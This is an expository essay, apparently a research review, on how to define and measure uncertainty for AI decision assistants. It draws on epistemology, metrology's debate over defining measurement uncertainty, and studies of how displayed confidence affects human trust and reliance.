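Whether the assistant is uncertain depends on what counts as knowledge. If nobody can know a falsehood, the assistant doesn't know the cause of the damage, so it lacks relevant knowledge and is uncertain. But nothing in the file distinguishes this report from a genuine one, so the assistant can't tell that it is uncertain and can't warn an employee. If firm belief is enough for knowledge, the assistant can accurately report that it is certain, but then the mistakes that most need a warning involve no uncertainty. Entropy also has this second problem, because it is zero whenever someone gives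 one possibility a probability of 100%, even if that possibility is false.

Philosophers disagree in a similar way about what evidence is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence* (2006), a prominent version of Bayesianism is naturally understood as treating a person's evidence as the beliefs they are psychologically certain of. Williamson, in *E = K, but what about R?*, holds that a person's evidence is everything they know, and that they can know only truths. He objects to subjective standards such as certainty because a Holocaust denier who is consistent and blinkered enough may do very well by them, even though most of the relevant evidence is public.

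Williamson accepts that people often can't tell what their evidence includes. A zoo visitor who sees a mule cleverly painted as a zebra will wrongly think "I saw a zebra" is part of his evidence, and he is in no position to find out that it isn't. Williamson replies that theories based on introspection have the same problem, because people are often unsure what is going on in their own minds. In *Why epistemology cannot be operationalized* (2008), he argues that people can always know whether they are following a rule only if the rule is trivial. If so, "be certain only of what you know" can still be a good rule, even though nobody can follow it infallibly.

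Williamson's view also allows for degrees of uncertainty. He measures how probable something is given all the truths a person knows, and a falsehood can be very probable on that basis. Suppose someone skilfully frames an innocent woman, and a detective becomes certain of her guilt. The detective doesn't know she is guilty, but does know where her fingerprints were and what the witnesses said. If those facts make guilt 97% probable, the entropy is 0.19 bits. The detective should have been slightly unsure and could have said so, so false certainty doesn't always hide much uncertainty.

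The philosopher Thomas Kelly raises a harder case, in which someone hallucinates blood on a knife. There is no blood, so the person doesn't know that there is. They might have known that there *appeared* to be blood, but people who suspect nothing seldom think about appearances, and a young child may be unable to. On Williamson's view they may then have no evidence for their belief, although it seems better justified than a belief adopted on a whim. Williamson accepts that they lack evidence, but says they are still reasonable in another sense, because they are using a good way of forming beliefs in unlucky circumstances. *The New Evil Demon Problem and the Nature of Evidence* (2025) argues instead that evidence is not limited to knowledge, so even radically deceived people can have justified beliefs.

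The best reply for the missing-knowledge definition is that people can know only truths, and that someone can be uncertain without being able to report it, just as a patient can have a fever without feeling ill. The error-probability definition needs a similar distinction, because an assistant that states 95% confidence may be right only 60% of the time. An auditor can discover this overconfidence by counting mistakes across many claims, but somebody has to phone the plumber to discover that the assistant lacks knowledge about the forged report.

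The definition works better when nobody believes anything false. Williamson describes a recruiter who reads some applications closely and skims those from candidates of the wrong race or gender. Everything the recruiter believes may be true, and his evidence may favour the candidate he chooses, but he has negligently failed to learn about the others. These gaps in his knowledge matter because he has an important decision to make. A secretary who reads the applications in the same way but has no part in the decision isn't equally negligent.

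### What counts as knowable

Under the narrow version of the definition, whether someone is uncertain depends on their means of finding out. Two people can consider different means without either making a mistake, so the same case may be uncertain given one set of means but not the other. If there is no reason to prefer either set, there seems to be no fact about how uncertain the case is.

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen largely accept this. As Kirchhof and colleagues summarize their view, the person building the model chooses whether to call an uncertainty epistemic or aleatoric, and the choice shows others which uncertainties that person intends to reduce. On this view, a chatbot's uncertainty becomes aleatoric when the chatbot stops asking questions, and becomes epistemic again if the chatbot thinks of another question.

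*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that two standard ways of identifying epistemic uncertainty can contradict each other. The proof uses an example much like this one. A machine stores the result of one fair coin toss. Its left button shows a fresh random heads or tails at every press, and its right button always shows the stored result. A learner who has seen only presses of the left button must predict what the right one will show.

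The learner has 1 bit of uncertainty, all of it from not knowing the stored result, so by the usual mathematical measure it is entirely epistemic. But epistemic uncertainty is also commonly defined as the part that more training data would remove. A million more presses of the left button would remove none of the learner's uncertainty, though one press of the right button would remove it all. Young therefore separates epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data would remove from epistemic uncertainty that only data from a different source would remove.

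The difference matters even when the training data include a little of what the learner needs. If one press in 10,000 is of the right button, the learner has a 90% chance of seeing nothing useful in 1,000 presses. An organization that sees high epistemic uncertainty and collects more of its usual data could waste a lot of money.

New information can also make irreducible uncertainty reducible. Suppose two sealed envelopes each contain a red or a blue card, chosen by separate coin tosses. Opening the first envelope doesn't help you guess the second card. Then a friend who has looked inside both says that the cards match. Your chance of guessing the second card's color is still 50%, but you could now learn it by opening the first envelope.

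Specifying the means and the deadline, as for claim B, answers the objection. Reducibility then depends on the description, just as an error frequency depends on the reference class, but people can usually agree on whether an employee has a telephone. On the narrow version, however, an insurer could reduce its uncertainty by disconnecting its phones. To prevent this, the insurer should report what is missing separately from whether anyone can obtain it.

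### Two hypotheses or any number

Even when people agree about what a learner believes, they may disagree about how much it doesn't know. To put numbers on the example from Kirchhof and colleagues of a learner left with only two hypotheses, suppose an insurer starts selling policies in a new town and wants to know what share of the claims there will be valid. The table compares three learners that all give the first claim a 50% probability of being valid.

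| Belief about the share of valid claims | Entropy of the first claim | Average entropy if the learner knew the share | Difference | Probability that the second claim is valid if the first is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either 0% or 100%, equally likely | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit | 100% |
| Anything from 0% to 100%, all equally likely | 1 bit | 0.72 bits | 0.28 bits | 67% |
| Exactly 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 | 50% |

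The difference in the fourth column is called mutual information. Researchers who measure epistemic uncertainty by disagreement between hypotheses often use it, and the first learner's value is the maximum.

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, consider this result wrong. They think a measure of epistemic uncertainty should be highest for the second learner, which has ruled out nothing, while the first has ruled out every share except two. In their view, mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses more than ignorance. It also rises from 0.04 to 0.08 bits when the range of plausible shares moves from 30–70% to 45–85%, even though the range is no wider.

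Kirchhof and colleagues describe a third approach, which measures how far a case is from the examples a learner has already seen. By this measure, the first learner's uncertainty could be high or low, depending on how many similar claims it had seen.

The last column of the table suggests that the first two approaches suit different purposes. For the first learner, investigating one claim would settle every later one, so mutual information is a good guide to whether a single investigation is worthwhile. The second learner has a long investigation ahead, and someone planning all of it would care more about how many hypotheses remain. The choice between the two approaches therefore depends on the purpose, as does the choice between error probability and entropy.

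Researchers also disagree about whether to count a model's limits as missing knowledge. Suppose an assistant assumes that repair costs rise in a straight line with the size of the damaged area, when they actually rise faster. More data will never remove the errors this assumption causes, so some researchers call this uncertainty aleatoric. Others call it epistemic, because someone could replace the straight line with a curve. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) likewise notes that a richer model can explain what a simpler one treats as noise.

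### Measures that don't separate

In practice, estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty often rise and fall together. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested this on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using twelve methods that represent uncertainty about a model's predicted probabilities. They split each model's total entropy into an aleatoric and an epistemic part and measured the rank correlation between the two, which would be 1 if both parts put the photographs in the same order.

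For the twelve methods, the rank correlations between the aleatoric and epistemic parts ranged from 0.78 to 0.99. On a smaller collection, eleven of the twelve reached at least 0.93. Kirchhof and colleagues give the range as 0.8 to 0.999. With correlations this high, a developer deciding whether to collect more data learns little from the epistemic part beyond what the aleatoric part already shows.

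This is stronger evidence against the formulas than against the distinction. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous photographs are also rarer in the training data, but Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. They also found two estimates with a correlation of only 0.15. One came from an ordinary image classifier, and the other measured how far a photograph was from the training images. The distance estimate was unrelated to how much human labellers disagreed about a photograph. It was also the best at detecting corrupted photographs, but it had been trained on the same type and strength of corruption, and its advantage disappeared when the corruption was slightly stronger.

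Kirchhof and colleagues present a counter-position to their own argument and agree with much of it. The two terms convey a method's rough purpose and remain useful during training, when developers choose which examples to have labelled. Kirchhof and colleagues ask only that users define the terms and say what the estimates are for.

Engineers have also argued over the distinction between epistemic and aleatory uncertainty. A National Academies panel that reviewed guidance on earthquake hazards objected to a theorem cited in support of the distinction, because it showed neither how to separate the two kinds in practice nor how to make decisions with them. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, still call it critical to model both accurately. A report from PNNL, a US national laboratory, describes the view that an ambiguous label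 is unimportant if it doesn't affect what decision-makers learn from a study. An analyst can check this by changing the label and seeing whether the advice changes. For claim A, the label makes no difference as long as everyone knows that no more documents are coming.

### Possibilities that nobody listed

To measure what is unknown, someone has to list the possibilities, so the measurement will omit any possibility they haven't thought of, however important it is.

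For example, suppose a ceiling is wet, and the assistant gives a 70% probability that a burst pipe caused it and a 30% probability that a slow leak did. The entropy is 0.88 bits. Then an employee points out that the upstairs neighbour's washing machine could have overflowed. If the assistant gives this a probability of 20% and keeps the other two in the same ratio, they fall to 56% and 24%, and the entropy rises to 1.43 bits, even though nobody has learned anything new about the ceiling. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø call this way of adding a possibility "reverse Bayesianism", because it reverses the usual method of ruling possibilities out.

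The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a historical example. People once took the fact that many organisms are suited to their surroundings as strong evidence that God designed them. When Darwin proposed another explanation, he plausibly weakened that evidence, even for someone who had no reason to prefer his explanation. A believer in design could not have listed natural selection as an unknown before anyone had thought of it.

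The economist Frank Knight argued in 1921 that business decisions are often too unlike one another for anyone to calculate probabilities from past cases. He called this "uncertainty" and kept the word "risk" for cases where people can calculate them. Unawareness is a more severe problem, because a person who can't assign a probability to a washing machine overflowing has at least thought of the possibility. In 1998 Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini proved that standard models of knowledge, in which a person considers a set of possible states and rules some out, can't represent unawareness in any useful way. Their proof assumes, among other things, that people can't know they are unaware of a specific possibility. Later models give each person a limited list of possibilities.

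It can be hard to notice a gap in your knowledge, even in a familiar subject. Williamson asks us to imagine an animal whose senses give it only true information. Almost none of this information has the form "I have no evidence about p", so to learn that it has no evidence about p, the animal would have to search everything it knows and find nothing about p. People sometimes do this when they try to remember something, wait, and give up, and until they give up they don't know whether they know it.

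These problems don't refute the definition. An assistant that has never considered washing machines lacks relevant knowledge, so it is uncertain in the defined sense even though it can't say what it lacks. The problems can also be partly remedied. A checklist makes familiar gaps easy to search for, and software can reliably do this search on a file of documents. For unfamiliar gaps, the assistant can add "something else" to its list and estimate from experience how likely that is.

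I. J. Good published a simple method for estimating the probability of something not seen before in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. If 20 of the last 1,000 claims each had a cause that appeared only once, the probability that the next claim has a new cause is about 20/1,000, or 2%. The method assumes that the next claim comes from the same mix as the others, so it won't help with something that changes the whole business. It also gives only a probability, so the employee still won't know what to look for.

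An unlisted possibility distorts confidence too. In the example, the assistant's 70% for a burst pipe should have been 56%. But if this happens often, the assistant will be right less often than it predicts. A record of errors has a clear advantage here, because the insurer can use it to discover the problem without knowing which possibilities were missing.

### Reasoning that nobody has finished

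People can also have all the relevant facts and still not know the answer. Suppose an insurance policy pays only if losses exceed $5,000, and a claim file contains 60 receipts. An employee who has just read them has all the information needed, but doesn't know whether to pay until they add up the amounts. A mathematician may know every axiom needed to prove a statement without knowing whether the statement is true.

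Standard probability theory cannot represent this kind of ignorance. A logical truth holds in every possible state, and the probabilities of all the states sum to 1, so anyone whose credences obey the laws of probability must give every logical truth a probability of 1. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience. It implies that the mathematician should have been certain of the theorem from the start, with an entropy of zero.

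One argument for the requirement is that people who violate it will accept bets that are bound to lose. Someone who is 60% sure of a true theorem would accept 70 cents now in return for promising to pay $1 if the theorem is true, and so would lose 30 cents. But they couldn't know the loss was certain without proving the theorem, so the argument doesn't help someone who is still working on the proof.

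In *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, Dogramaci (2018) examines three responses to the problem. The most common is that an ideally rational person should be logically omniscient, even if real people aren't. Dogramaci argues that no interpretation of "ideally rational" makes this claim defensible. The second response replaces logically possible states with ways the person thinks the world might be. Totals of $4,900 and $5,100 are then both possible until the employee does the sum. The third, held by some philosophers, requires people to draw only the conclusions they could reach with a limited amount of reasoning.

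The problem is serious if uncertainty means missing *information*, as in Shannon's formula, but less so if it means missing *knowledge*. Williamson (2009) points out that deduction is useful because it extends what people know. The employee therefore lacks knowledge until the sum is finished. To cover such cases, the definition must count the results of unfinished reasoning as missing knowledge, and time and computing power as ways to obtain it. An employee with two minutes to spare is then uncertain about the total on the narrow version, while a mathematician who has an hour to solve a problem that would take a year is uncertain only on the broad version.

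Unfinished reasoning is harder to plan for than a missing document. The employee can guess how long it will take to get a plumber's report, but a mathematician may not know whether a proof will take an hour or a decade, or whether the conjecture is false.

The error-probability definition also needs adjusting for mathematical questions. If credences must obey the laws of probability, confidence in a mathematical answer can only be 0% or 100%. Researchers can still score a mathematician's stated confidence over many problems, as Khaitan and colleagues did with a language model's estimates on 87 problems, but someone has to choose which problems to group together.

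### Testing a statement of what is unknown

A proper scoring rule rewards forecasters for stating the probabilities they believe, but it doesn't by itself reward an accurate account of why they are unsure. Suppose one forecaster knows that a coin is fair, and another knows that a different coin has either two heads or two tails, each equally likely. Both should give heads a 50% probability, so they will get the same score for one toss whatever the result. Young reports that Bengs and colleagues proved in 2022 that minimizing prediction losses gives a model no incentive to represent uncertainty about the probability itself faithfully.

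Calibration doesn't help either, just as it didn't distinguish claim A from claim B. If many learners each faced their own copy of Young's machine and gave the right button a 50% probability of showing heads, they would be perfectly calibrated, even though each could have found out what the button shows by pressing it once.

A better test is to ask about several related outcomes. The probability that two tosses of the same coin will match is 50% for the fair coin and 100% for the trick coin. A forecaster who mixed up the two kinds of ignorance would lose points on this question. The same test works for the learners, who should predict that two presses of the right button will give the same result even though they don't know what that result will be.

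Developers often measure epistemic uncertainty by training several models and checking how much their predictions differ. Young tested this method on a version of the problem in which the informative source was wrong 10% of the time. The true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.53 bits throughout training, but disagreement among eight small neural networks fell from 0.33 to 0.0005 bits because they all learned that the best prediction was 50%.

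Young also proposes a test of the claim that more data of the same kind can't help. The test is to measure the uncertainty with a small and a large amount of data, and reject the claim if the uncertainty falls by more than chance would explain. In simulations, the test rejected the claim in all ten runs where more data could help and in none of the ten where it couldn't. But the test can't confirm the claim, because a very slow fall may look like no fall. It also requires calculating the uncertainty exactly, which is seldom possible outside a simulation.

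For most decisions, a simpler test is to obtain the missing item and see whether the decision changes. A single case proves little, because a plumber's report that confirms the assistant's answer could still have overturned it. Over many cases, though, the assistant's stated confidence implies how often its answer should change. If it is 70% confident and the missing document would settle the matter, the document should change its answer in about 30 of 100 such cases. At 95% confidence, it should change about five. If the documents never change any answers, they weren't relevant to the decision, even if the assistant was right that they were missing.

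The insurer could also ask the assistant how likely it is to change its answer after seeing the document, then score that probability like any other. This tests missing knowledge by counting correct and incorrect forecasts, much as a test of confidence does, so the two definitions are less independent in practice than in principle.

Such a test has to include files that the assistant called complete, or it will detect only false alarms. An insurer could choose 100 of these files at random and pay for a full investigation of each. If ordinary inquiries turn up facts that change ten of the answers, the assistant has been overlooking gaps. Where an investigation is too expensive, developers can remove a known detail from a complete file and see whether the assistant notices, as Matsnev did with shopping requests. This costs less, but it tests only for gaps the developers thought of.

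The insurer can look for other gaps by reviewing wrong answers. For each one, an employee looks for a fact that would have prevented the mistake and checks whether the assistant had listed it as unknown. Some mistakes will have no such fact, because no information available at the time would have prevented them. But if overflowing washing machines explain a dozen wrong answers and appear in none of the assistant's lists, the insurer can add them to the checklist.

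## How measurement science has argued over the same choice

Since the 1970s, specialists in metrology, the science of measurement, have argued about whether uncertainty means how far a result may be from the truth or how much remains unknown given the available information. They adopted the second definition in an international guide in 1993, but still disagree about the wording.

### From error to uncertainty

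A measurement error is the measured value minus the true value. If a ring weighs 5.0 grams and a scale shows 5.3, the error is 0.3 grams. Metrologists traditionally used "uncertainty" to mean a limit on the likely size of this error. *Truth and Uncertainty at the Crossroads* (Possolo, 2021) quotes Churchill Eisenhart and Ronald Collé, who in 1980 defined a measurement's uncertainty as a "credible estimate of the likely limits to its actual error". This is close to the error-probability definition, but it concerns the size of an error instead of the probability of one, because almost every measurement is slightly wrong.

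Laboratories worked out these limits in different ways. In 1977 the world's highest authority in metrology, the International Committee for Weights and Measures, asked for a common method. Its bureau sent a questionnaire to 32 national laboratories. Almost all of the 21 that replied by early 1979 wanted a common procedure, but they disagreed on which one. Experts from 11 laboratories drew up a short recommendation in 1980, and a larger group developed it into the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*.

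One problem was how to treat an error that stays the same from one reading to the next. Repeated readings from a scale vary, and a laboratory can calculate their spread. But if the scale always reads 0.4 grams too high, repeating the readings will not reveal the error, and a single fixed error has no frequency distribution. Some metrologists therefore gave such errors "safe bounds" and kept them separate from the errors that vary. The Guide instead allows probabilities to be degrees of belief, so that a laboratory can describe both kinds of error by a standard deviation and combine them.

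Suppose an insurer's employee weighs a ring several times on a kitchen scale. The variation in the readings gives their average a standard deviation of 0.3 grams. The employee judges from the maker's specifications that the scale's constant error has a standard deviation of 0.4 grams. The combined standard uncertainty is √(0.3² + 0.4²), or 0.5 grams. If the average reading is 5.0 grams, the ring probably weighs between 4 and 6 grams. The probability is about 95% if the employee's beliefs about the weight follow a bell curve.

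Metrologists call the list of these contributions an uncertainty budget, and it helps them decide what to do next. Calibrating the scale perfectly would reduce the total from 0.5 to 0.3 grams, while taking more readings could never reduce it below 0.4 grams. The employee could not choose between the two knowing only the total.

The current text of the Guide, *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), comes from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), a body of eight international organizations. The Guide calls the true value and the error "unknowable", and defines uncertainty as a parameter that characterizes "the dispersion of the values that could reasonably be attributed to the measurand". The measurand is the quantity someone intends to measure, here the ring's weight.

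The Guide's standard example is a result that happens to have a negligible error but a large uncertainty. If the ring really weighs 5.0 grams, the kitchen scale's reading is exactly right, but the employee can't know this and still has an uncertainty of 0.5 grams. An error can also be larger than the stated uncertainty. Suppose a jeweller's scale shows 5.03 grams for the same ring, with a stated uncertainty of 0.01 grams, and nobody knows that the scale was dropped after its last calibration. The error is 0.03 grams, three times the stated uncertainty.

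The third edition of JCGM's vocabulary of metrology, as JCGM quotes it, also defines measurement uncertainty as a parameter. It is never below zero, and it describes how widely the values that someone attributes to the measurand are spread, given the information they used. Two laboratories can therefore give different uncertainties for the same reading without either making a mistake, if only one has the scale's calibration record. In this respect the definition resembles the missing-knowledge definition, although the parameter does not identify what is missing.

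### Defining uncertainty by something nobody knows

Von Clarmann, Compernolle and Hase (2022), in *Truth and uncertainty*, argue that the Guide gives a bad reason for avoiding the true value. A definition may mention a quantity that nobody knows, because defining a quantity is a separate task from finding its value. For example, the height of the Colossus of Rhodes is well defined, though nobody can measure it today.

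The Guide's drafters called their definition operational, meaning that the procedure for finding a quantity determines what the quantity is. Von Clarmann and his co-authors reply that the Guide allows several procedures, which may give different figures. The Guide also says that people use the same data to evaluate uncertainty whichever concept they prefer, so if the procedure determines the meaning, the error and uncertainty concepts must be the same.

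They also think the true value returns "through the back door", because the Guide's definition mentions the measurand, and a value of the measurand is what other people call its true value. The arithmetic supports them, because the error is 5.0 grams minus the ring's true weight once the scale has shown 5.0 grams. If the employee's beliefs about the true weight have a standard deviation of 0.5 grams, their beliefs about the error have the same standard deviation.

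Anyone who uses a measurement to decide something needs the link to the truth. Suppose the insurer will pay only if the ring weighs at least 4.5 grams. That limit is one standard deviation below the reading, so on a bell curve there is an 84% probability that the ring is heavy enough. This probability is the assistant's confidence if it answers "pay", and it makes sense only if the spread describes beliefs about the ring's true weight.

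Even then, the 84% leaves out what the employee knew before weighing the ring. Von Clarmann and his co-authors compare this mistake to assuming that if half of Covid patients have a fever, half of the people with a fever have Covid. Suppose records show that rings of this design weigh 4.0 grams on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The records and the scale are equally precise, so by Bayes' theorem the best estimate is halfway between them, at 4.5 grams. The probability that the ring is heavy enough falls to 50%. Von Clarmann and his co-authors are surprised that the Guide, which some of its supporters describe as Bayesian, does not explicitly include this step.

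A referee defended the Guide in *Review #3*, arguing that uncertainties can be useful without any claim about how close a result is to the true value. For instance, people can use them to check whether two instruments give consistent results. The authors replied that closeness to the true value is exactly what users of the data want to know. The referee is right that the check doesn't require anyone to know the true value, but it assumes that both instruments are measuring the same thing.

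The paper itself recommends such checks, because nobody can prove that an uncertainty budget includes every source of error. If two instruments consistently differ by more than their combined uncertainties allow, at least one budget is too small. Otherwise, people can keep using both budgets, though the instruments might share an error. Possolo (2022), in *AMT-2021-157*, gives the example of the Hubble tension. This disagreement between measurements of how fast the universe is expanding may come from sources of error that nobody has identified.

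Possolo, a statistician at the US standards institute NIST, refereed the paper too and agreed that the two concepts are not fundamentally different. He thought the paper overstated the Guide's opposition to errors, since the word "error" appears 131 times in the Guide. People still explain one concept in terms of the other. For example, *An Introduction to Measurement Uncertainty* (2026) warns readers not to confuse error with uncertainty, then describes uncertainty as the possible range of the error.

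The objection to the Guide's argument is convincing, but it does not show that the Guide's methods are wrong. A laboratory has to calculate uncertainty from the information it has, however uncertainty is defined.

### A proposal to define uncertainty as doubt

JCGM's 2023 introduction to its *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* described uncertainty as doubt about the measurand's true value. The wording came from a 2015 NIST guide by Possolo, who traces its history in *Measurement uncertainty redefined* (2025). In 2025 JCGM considered a similar definition for the fourth edition of its vocabulary: "doubt about the value of the measurand that remains after making a measurement". According to a note, the definition omitted "true" only because the word was redundant.

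Walter Bich, who leads JCGM's working group on the Guide, presented the case for the change at a webinar that July. In his slides, *Measurement uncertainty* (Bich, 2025), he argues that the existing definition is too easy to confuse with standard uncertainty, which is only one way of expressing doubt. The word "parameter" also fits badly when someone measures several related quantities at once, or when the result is a category instead of a number. The new definition would extend easily to categories, including those that AI systems assign. Laboratories would calculate standard deviations and intervals as they do now.

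Mari, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *What is measurement uncertainty?*, agree that "parameter" is too narrow but object to the replacement, "doubt", on three grounds, including that it turns uncertainty from a mathematical entity into a psychological one. They ask whether metrologists would now list doubts for a psychologist to analyze. That question is a little unfair, because a note to the proposal says that a probability distribution can fully describe the doubt. But the definition has a problem if doubt is a subjective state of mind, as Bich's slides say, because a technician who wrongly trusts a broken scale may feel none. The Guide's phrase "could reasonably be attributed" sets a standard that does not depend on how the technician feels.

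Mari and colleagues also object that the doubt concerns a true value, which people generally don't know, instead of the measured value, which they do. They want a definition that people can accept even if they deny that true values exist. In their view, doubting the "validity" of a measured value could mean doubting that it is true, that it properly conveys what the measurement revealed, or that someone recorded it correctly. This flexibility makes agreement easier, but two laboratories could accept the same definition and mean different things by it.

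Their remaining objection is that many quantities have no single true value. A slightly oval ring might be 17.8 millimetres across in one direction and 18.2 in another, so even a perfect instrument could not find a single diameter. According to the vocabulary's entry on the *true quantity value*, definitions always leave out some detail, so a set of values fits each one. Bich's slides cite the Guide's answer to such cases, which is to measure several quantities, such as the largest and smallest diameters. Mari and colleagues reply that people seldom define everyday quantities so exactly, and that requiring them to is usually inappropriate. They would prefer to keep the old definition but replace "parameter" with "mathematical entity".

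The proposal did not get into the draft. According to the minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), about 450 people answered two questions at the webinar. Two-thirds favoured the new definition, but half said they needed more justification to form an opinion, so some people may have misunderstood the questions. The working groups on the Guide and the vocabulary agreed on ten related entries but not on uncertainty, and the vocabulary group kept the third edition's definition.

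JCGM then sent the draft to its member organizations for a vote. Two of them, ISO and IEC, scheduled their ballot on the *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* for 21 April to 14 July 2026. JCGM decided to consider only editorial comments for this edition, so approving the draft would leave the old definition in place.

### What carries over to decisions

The Colossus argument applies directly to decisions. An insurer can define an error as paying an invalid claim, and ask how probable that error is, without knowing whether any particular claim is valid. If the assistant guesses correctly on a claim with 50% confidence, its success is like the kitchen scale's lucky reading. It does not show that the assistant was certain, or that it should have been.

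The method of comparing instruments also works for decisions. If two assistants are each right on 95% of the same claims, they can disagree on at most 10% of them, because at least one is wrong whenever they disagree. If they disagree on 25%, at least one of them is wrong on 12.5% or more. The insurer can find this out before it learns which claims were valid. Agreement is less informative, since both assistants may have learned the same mistakes.

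Von Clarmann and his co-authors also want laboratories to report constant and varying errors separately, because different users need different figures. A constant error in a thermometer doesn't matter to someone measuring how fast temperatures are rising, since it cancels out. Similarly, if confidence is ten points too high on every claim, an employee can still tell which claims are most doubtful, but an insurer that relies on it will underestimate its losses from mistakes.

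The Guide keeps error out of its definition of uncertainty mainly because the error in a measurement usually can't be known. A laboratory that weighs a ring seldom learns its exact weight, because even a better scale only provides another measurement. This reason is much weaker for decisions, because people can count the mistakes they discover and compare them with the stated confidence. For example, an ombudsman may overturn a refusal, or a programmer's patch may fail its tests.

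On this point, measurements and decisions differ only in degree. Some decisions never get a clear verdict, while a laboratory can test a scale with a reference weight it knows very precisely. The draft vocabulary allows for this by defining error relative to a reference value, which can be a true value but doesn't have to be. An insurer does much the same when it treats the majority view of its senior assessors as the correct answer.

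## Which definition helps people trust a system the right amount

An employee who uses the insurance assistant has to decide, claim by claim, whether to follow its answer. Trust calibration is the match between how much a person relies on a system and how reliable the system is. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews cases where people relied on automation too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to notice a faulty navigation system for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

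Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour. An employee may trust the assistant but not use it because it takes too long to open, or may distrust it but follow its advice because forty claims are waiting. Asking people how much they trust a system can therefore give a different result from watching whether they rely on it.

Trust, like confidence, can be right on average without distinguishing more reliable claims from less reliable ones. If the assistant is right on 90% of simple claims and 50% of an equal number of difficult ones, an employee who expects 70% on every claim is calibrated but has what Lee and See call poor resolution. To do better, the employee needs information about the individual claim, which could be its probability of being right or a statement of what is unknown.

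### The argument for showing confidence

Suppose the employee, working alone, is right on 70% of both simple and difficult claims, and the assistant alone is also right on 70% overall. If the assistant displays 90% on the simple claims and 50% on the difficult ones, the employee can follow it on the simple claims and ignore it on the difficult ones. The employee will then be right 80% of the time, even if nobody knows why the difficult claims are difficult.

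The gain depends on the employee and the assistant having different weaknesses. If the employee were right on 80% of simple claims and 45% of difficult ones, the assistant would be better at both. The best policy would then be to follow the assistant every time, with or without the displayed numbers.

This seems to have happened in an early experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*. According to *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), people who saw confidence scores accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones, as the designers would have hoped. Their decisions didn't improve, because they, too, struggled with the cases on which the AI had low confidence.

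A displayed 90% can mislead even when the employee and the assistant have different weaknesses. It is the assistant's accuracy across all the simple claims, but the employee needs it only when they disagree with the assistant. If there are two possible answers, and the employee and the assistant make mistakes independently, the assistant is right and the employee wrong on 27% of simple claims (0.9 × 0.3), and the reverse is true on 7% (0.1 × 0.7). When they disagree, the assistant is therefore right 79% of the time. Following the higher number is still correct here, but by a smaller margin than the 90% suggests.

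Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, found a much worse version of this at two trivia tournaments. Teams drawn from 23 experienced players first agreed on an answer, then saw answers from two AI systems with confidence scores and short explanations, and gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, a randomly chosen AI's answers 59.4%, and the teams' final answers 81.7%. People and machines clearly had different strengths, so the tournaments were a fair test of the argument for showing confidence.

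But the confidence scores contributed almost nothing. One of the researchers watched recordings to find out why teams revised their answers. Teams cited a confidence score in only 2.2% of decisions, and were right in 52.3% of those. They were always right when they went by agreement between the AIs, and right 92.4% of the time when they went by their own knowledge. The 52.3% figure is based on few decisions. Also, different people had built the 16 AI systems, so 90% confidence from one did not mean the same as 90% from another.

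In one question, a team had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One AI answered carbon with 93% confidence, and another answered nitrogen with 87%. Nitrogen is correct, so anyone who followed the higher confidence would have been wrong. The team had already said nitrogen, and the second AI's explanation gave them a reason to keep that answer.

### Whether people know their own accuracy

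To follow whichever is higher, the employee also has to know how often they themselves are right. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) reports that people were more accurate when they were more confident (a within-person correlation of 0.48). The paper describes this as a sign of fairly good calibration, but a correlation, like AUROC, can be high even if every confidence rating is too high. Someone who says they are 95% confident but is right 70% of the time would overrule an assistant that was correctly displaying 80%.

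In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 participants visual puzzles and told them that the AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past. On their own, the participants solved 37.0% of the puzzles, with an average confidence of 3.66 out of 5. After seeing the AI's answers, they got 49.8% right, though they would probably have done far better by copying every answer. Each extra point of confidence in their own answer lowered the odds of switching to a conflicting answer from the AI by about 42%.

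The researchers then showed an explanation of the AI's answer, either in words or as a map of which parts of the picture had influenced it. Accuracy stayed about the same, at 48.8%, while confidence rose to 3.81. A display can make people surer of themselves without making them better at the task, which distorts the comparison they are supposed to make.

### Whether the number has to be calibrated

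In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) tested the remaining assumption, that the displayed number should match how often answers are correct. They trained a neural network to forecast rain from Australian weather records, then recalibrated it, cutting its expected calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008. Five groups of 30 online workers each saw 20 forecasts. After each forecast, the workers rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity, learned whether it had rained, and rated their trust in the system.

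Some groups saw the original probabilities, and others saw the recalibrated ones. For another group, Nizri and colleagues adjusted the recalibrated probabilities using prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people weigh gains, losses and chances. According to the formula the researchers used, people treat a stated 90% as about 79% and a stated 10% as about 17%. The researchers therefore made the displayed numbers more extreme so that people would perceive the true ones.

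The adjusted numbers brought people's decisions closer to the forecasts, significantly more than any other version did. Calibration alone was not enough to do this. A second experiment, on approving loans, showed the same pattern. The choice of numbers made no apparent difference in either experiment to how much people said they trusted the system, so a designer who relied on the trust ratings would have missed the effect.

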